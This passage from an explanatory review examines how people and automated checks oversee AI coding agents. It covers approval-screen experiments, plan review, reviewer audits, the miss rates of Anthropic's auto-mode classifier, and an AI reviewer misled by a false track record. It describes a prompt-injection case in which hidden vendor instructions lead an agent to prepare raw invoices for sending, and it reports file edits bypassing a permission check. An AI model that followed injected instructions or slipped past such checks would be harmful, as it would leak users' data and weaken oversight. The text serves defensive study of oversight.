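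Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested an approval screen that describes an action's consequences. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine. The new screen shows the user's original restriction and a statement that the attachment contains raw invoice rows.

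Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

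Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens is less certain, because after adjustment the data are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a developer would normally see. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, users of the best screen would refuse about 142 harmless requests for every 1,000. At 200 prompts a day, they would also spend nearly two hours reading. The screen therefore makes more sense for a few important approvals than for every command.

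Another option is to approve a plan instead of individual actions. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans or otherwise gave them little attention. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, which is reasonable if mistakes are easy to undo at that stage. Felder and colleagues then gave 16 developers a structured plan that they could edit and comment on section by section. The developers felt more in control and made more changes to what the software should do and how to verify it, but they took longer. A test with planted flaws would show whether they also caught more mistakes.

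### Rotation and streak audits

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, auditing their decisions and having them practice without AI. Passi and Singh want independent reviewers to have the right to see incident records. Neither paper includes a trial of these measures.

Rotating reviewers should help with tiredness and boredom. It may do less to reduce excessive trust, because a new reviewer can adopt the team's confidence in a system, as the Royal Majesty's second officer probably did. New reviewers also know less about the work they are approving.

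A streak audit would re-examine a reviewer's decisions after a long unbroken run of approvals. The run alone is poor evidence of carelessness. Someone who reads every prompt and refuses 3% of them, scattered at random, has a 22% chance of approving the next 50. The auditor would learn much more by checking whether any of the 50 approved actions were harmful.

### Automated checks and their own clean records

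An automated check doesn't tire, and the performance of Anthropic's auto mode stayed the same as sessions got longer. It blocked 89% of planted commands, compared with 13.6% for human testers. Anthropic then had Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, add attacks to recorded coding sessions to find out what the check missed. After Anthropic improved the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

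Results depend heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because some file edits bypassed the check.

Anthropic has also added fixed limits to auto mode, which is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets outside the organization, however often the agent has behaved well. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from anything it could damage, relies even less on judgment. But Anthropic says sandboxes are hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

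Automated checks do not remove the original problem, because someone still has to decide how much to trust them. When a check wrongly allows a command, the error is recorded only if somebody notices the damage. After a year without visible trouble, a company may stop testing the check, just as the bookkeeper stopped looking at the paper invoices.

The same thing can happen when the overseer is itself an AI system. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI model review short financial briefs drafted by another. The reviewer could look up nine figures. Its instructions put the cost of each lookup at three minutes and the cost of a wrong figure reaching the client at 600 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than

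(9 × 3) / 600 = 4.5%

of drafts contained an error. In the main comparison, Lijo had planted an error in 30% of them. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

Given its instructions, the model was right to skip the check at 3%, but the record it had received was false. A warning to treat that record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified but still checked nothing. Lijo tested one AI model, so this is not evidence about people, but it shows that a false record can mislead even an overseer that never gets tired.

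A track record can justify less checking if someone has audited the items in it. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below 4.5% takes about 67 audited drafts with no errors. Lijo's drafting model produced 140 correct briefs when nobody planted mistakes, so a company could reasonably have stopped reviewing that kind of brief at those stakes.

Automated checks are much easier to audit than people. Estimating a detection rate of about 89% to within three percentage points takes roughly 420 planted commands. A human reviewer would need months to see that many among routine prompts, but a company could run them through an automated check after every update. The company would need to keep writing new commands, because developers who tune a check on the same ones will eventually learn only how well it handles those.
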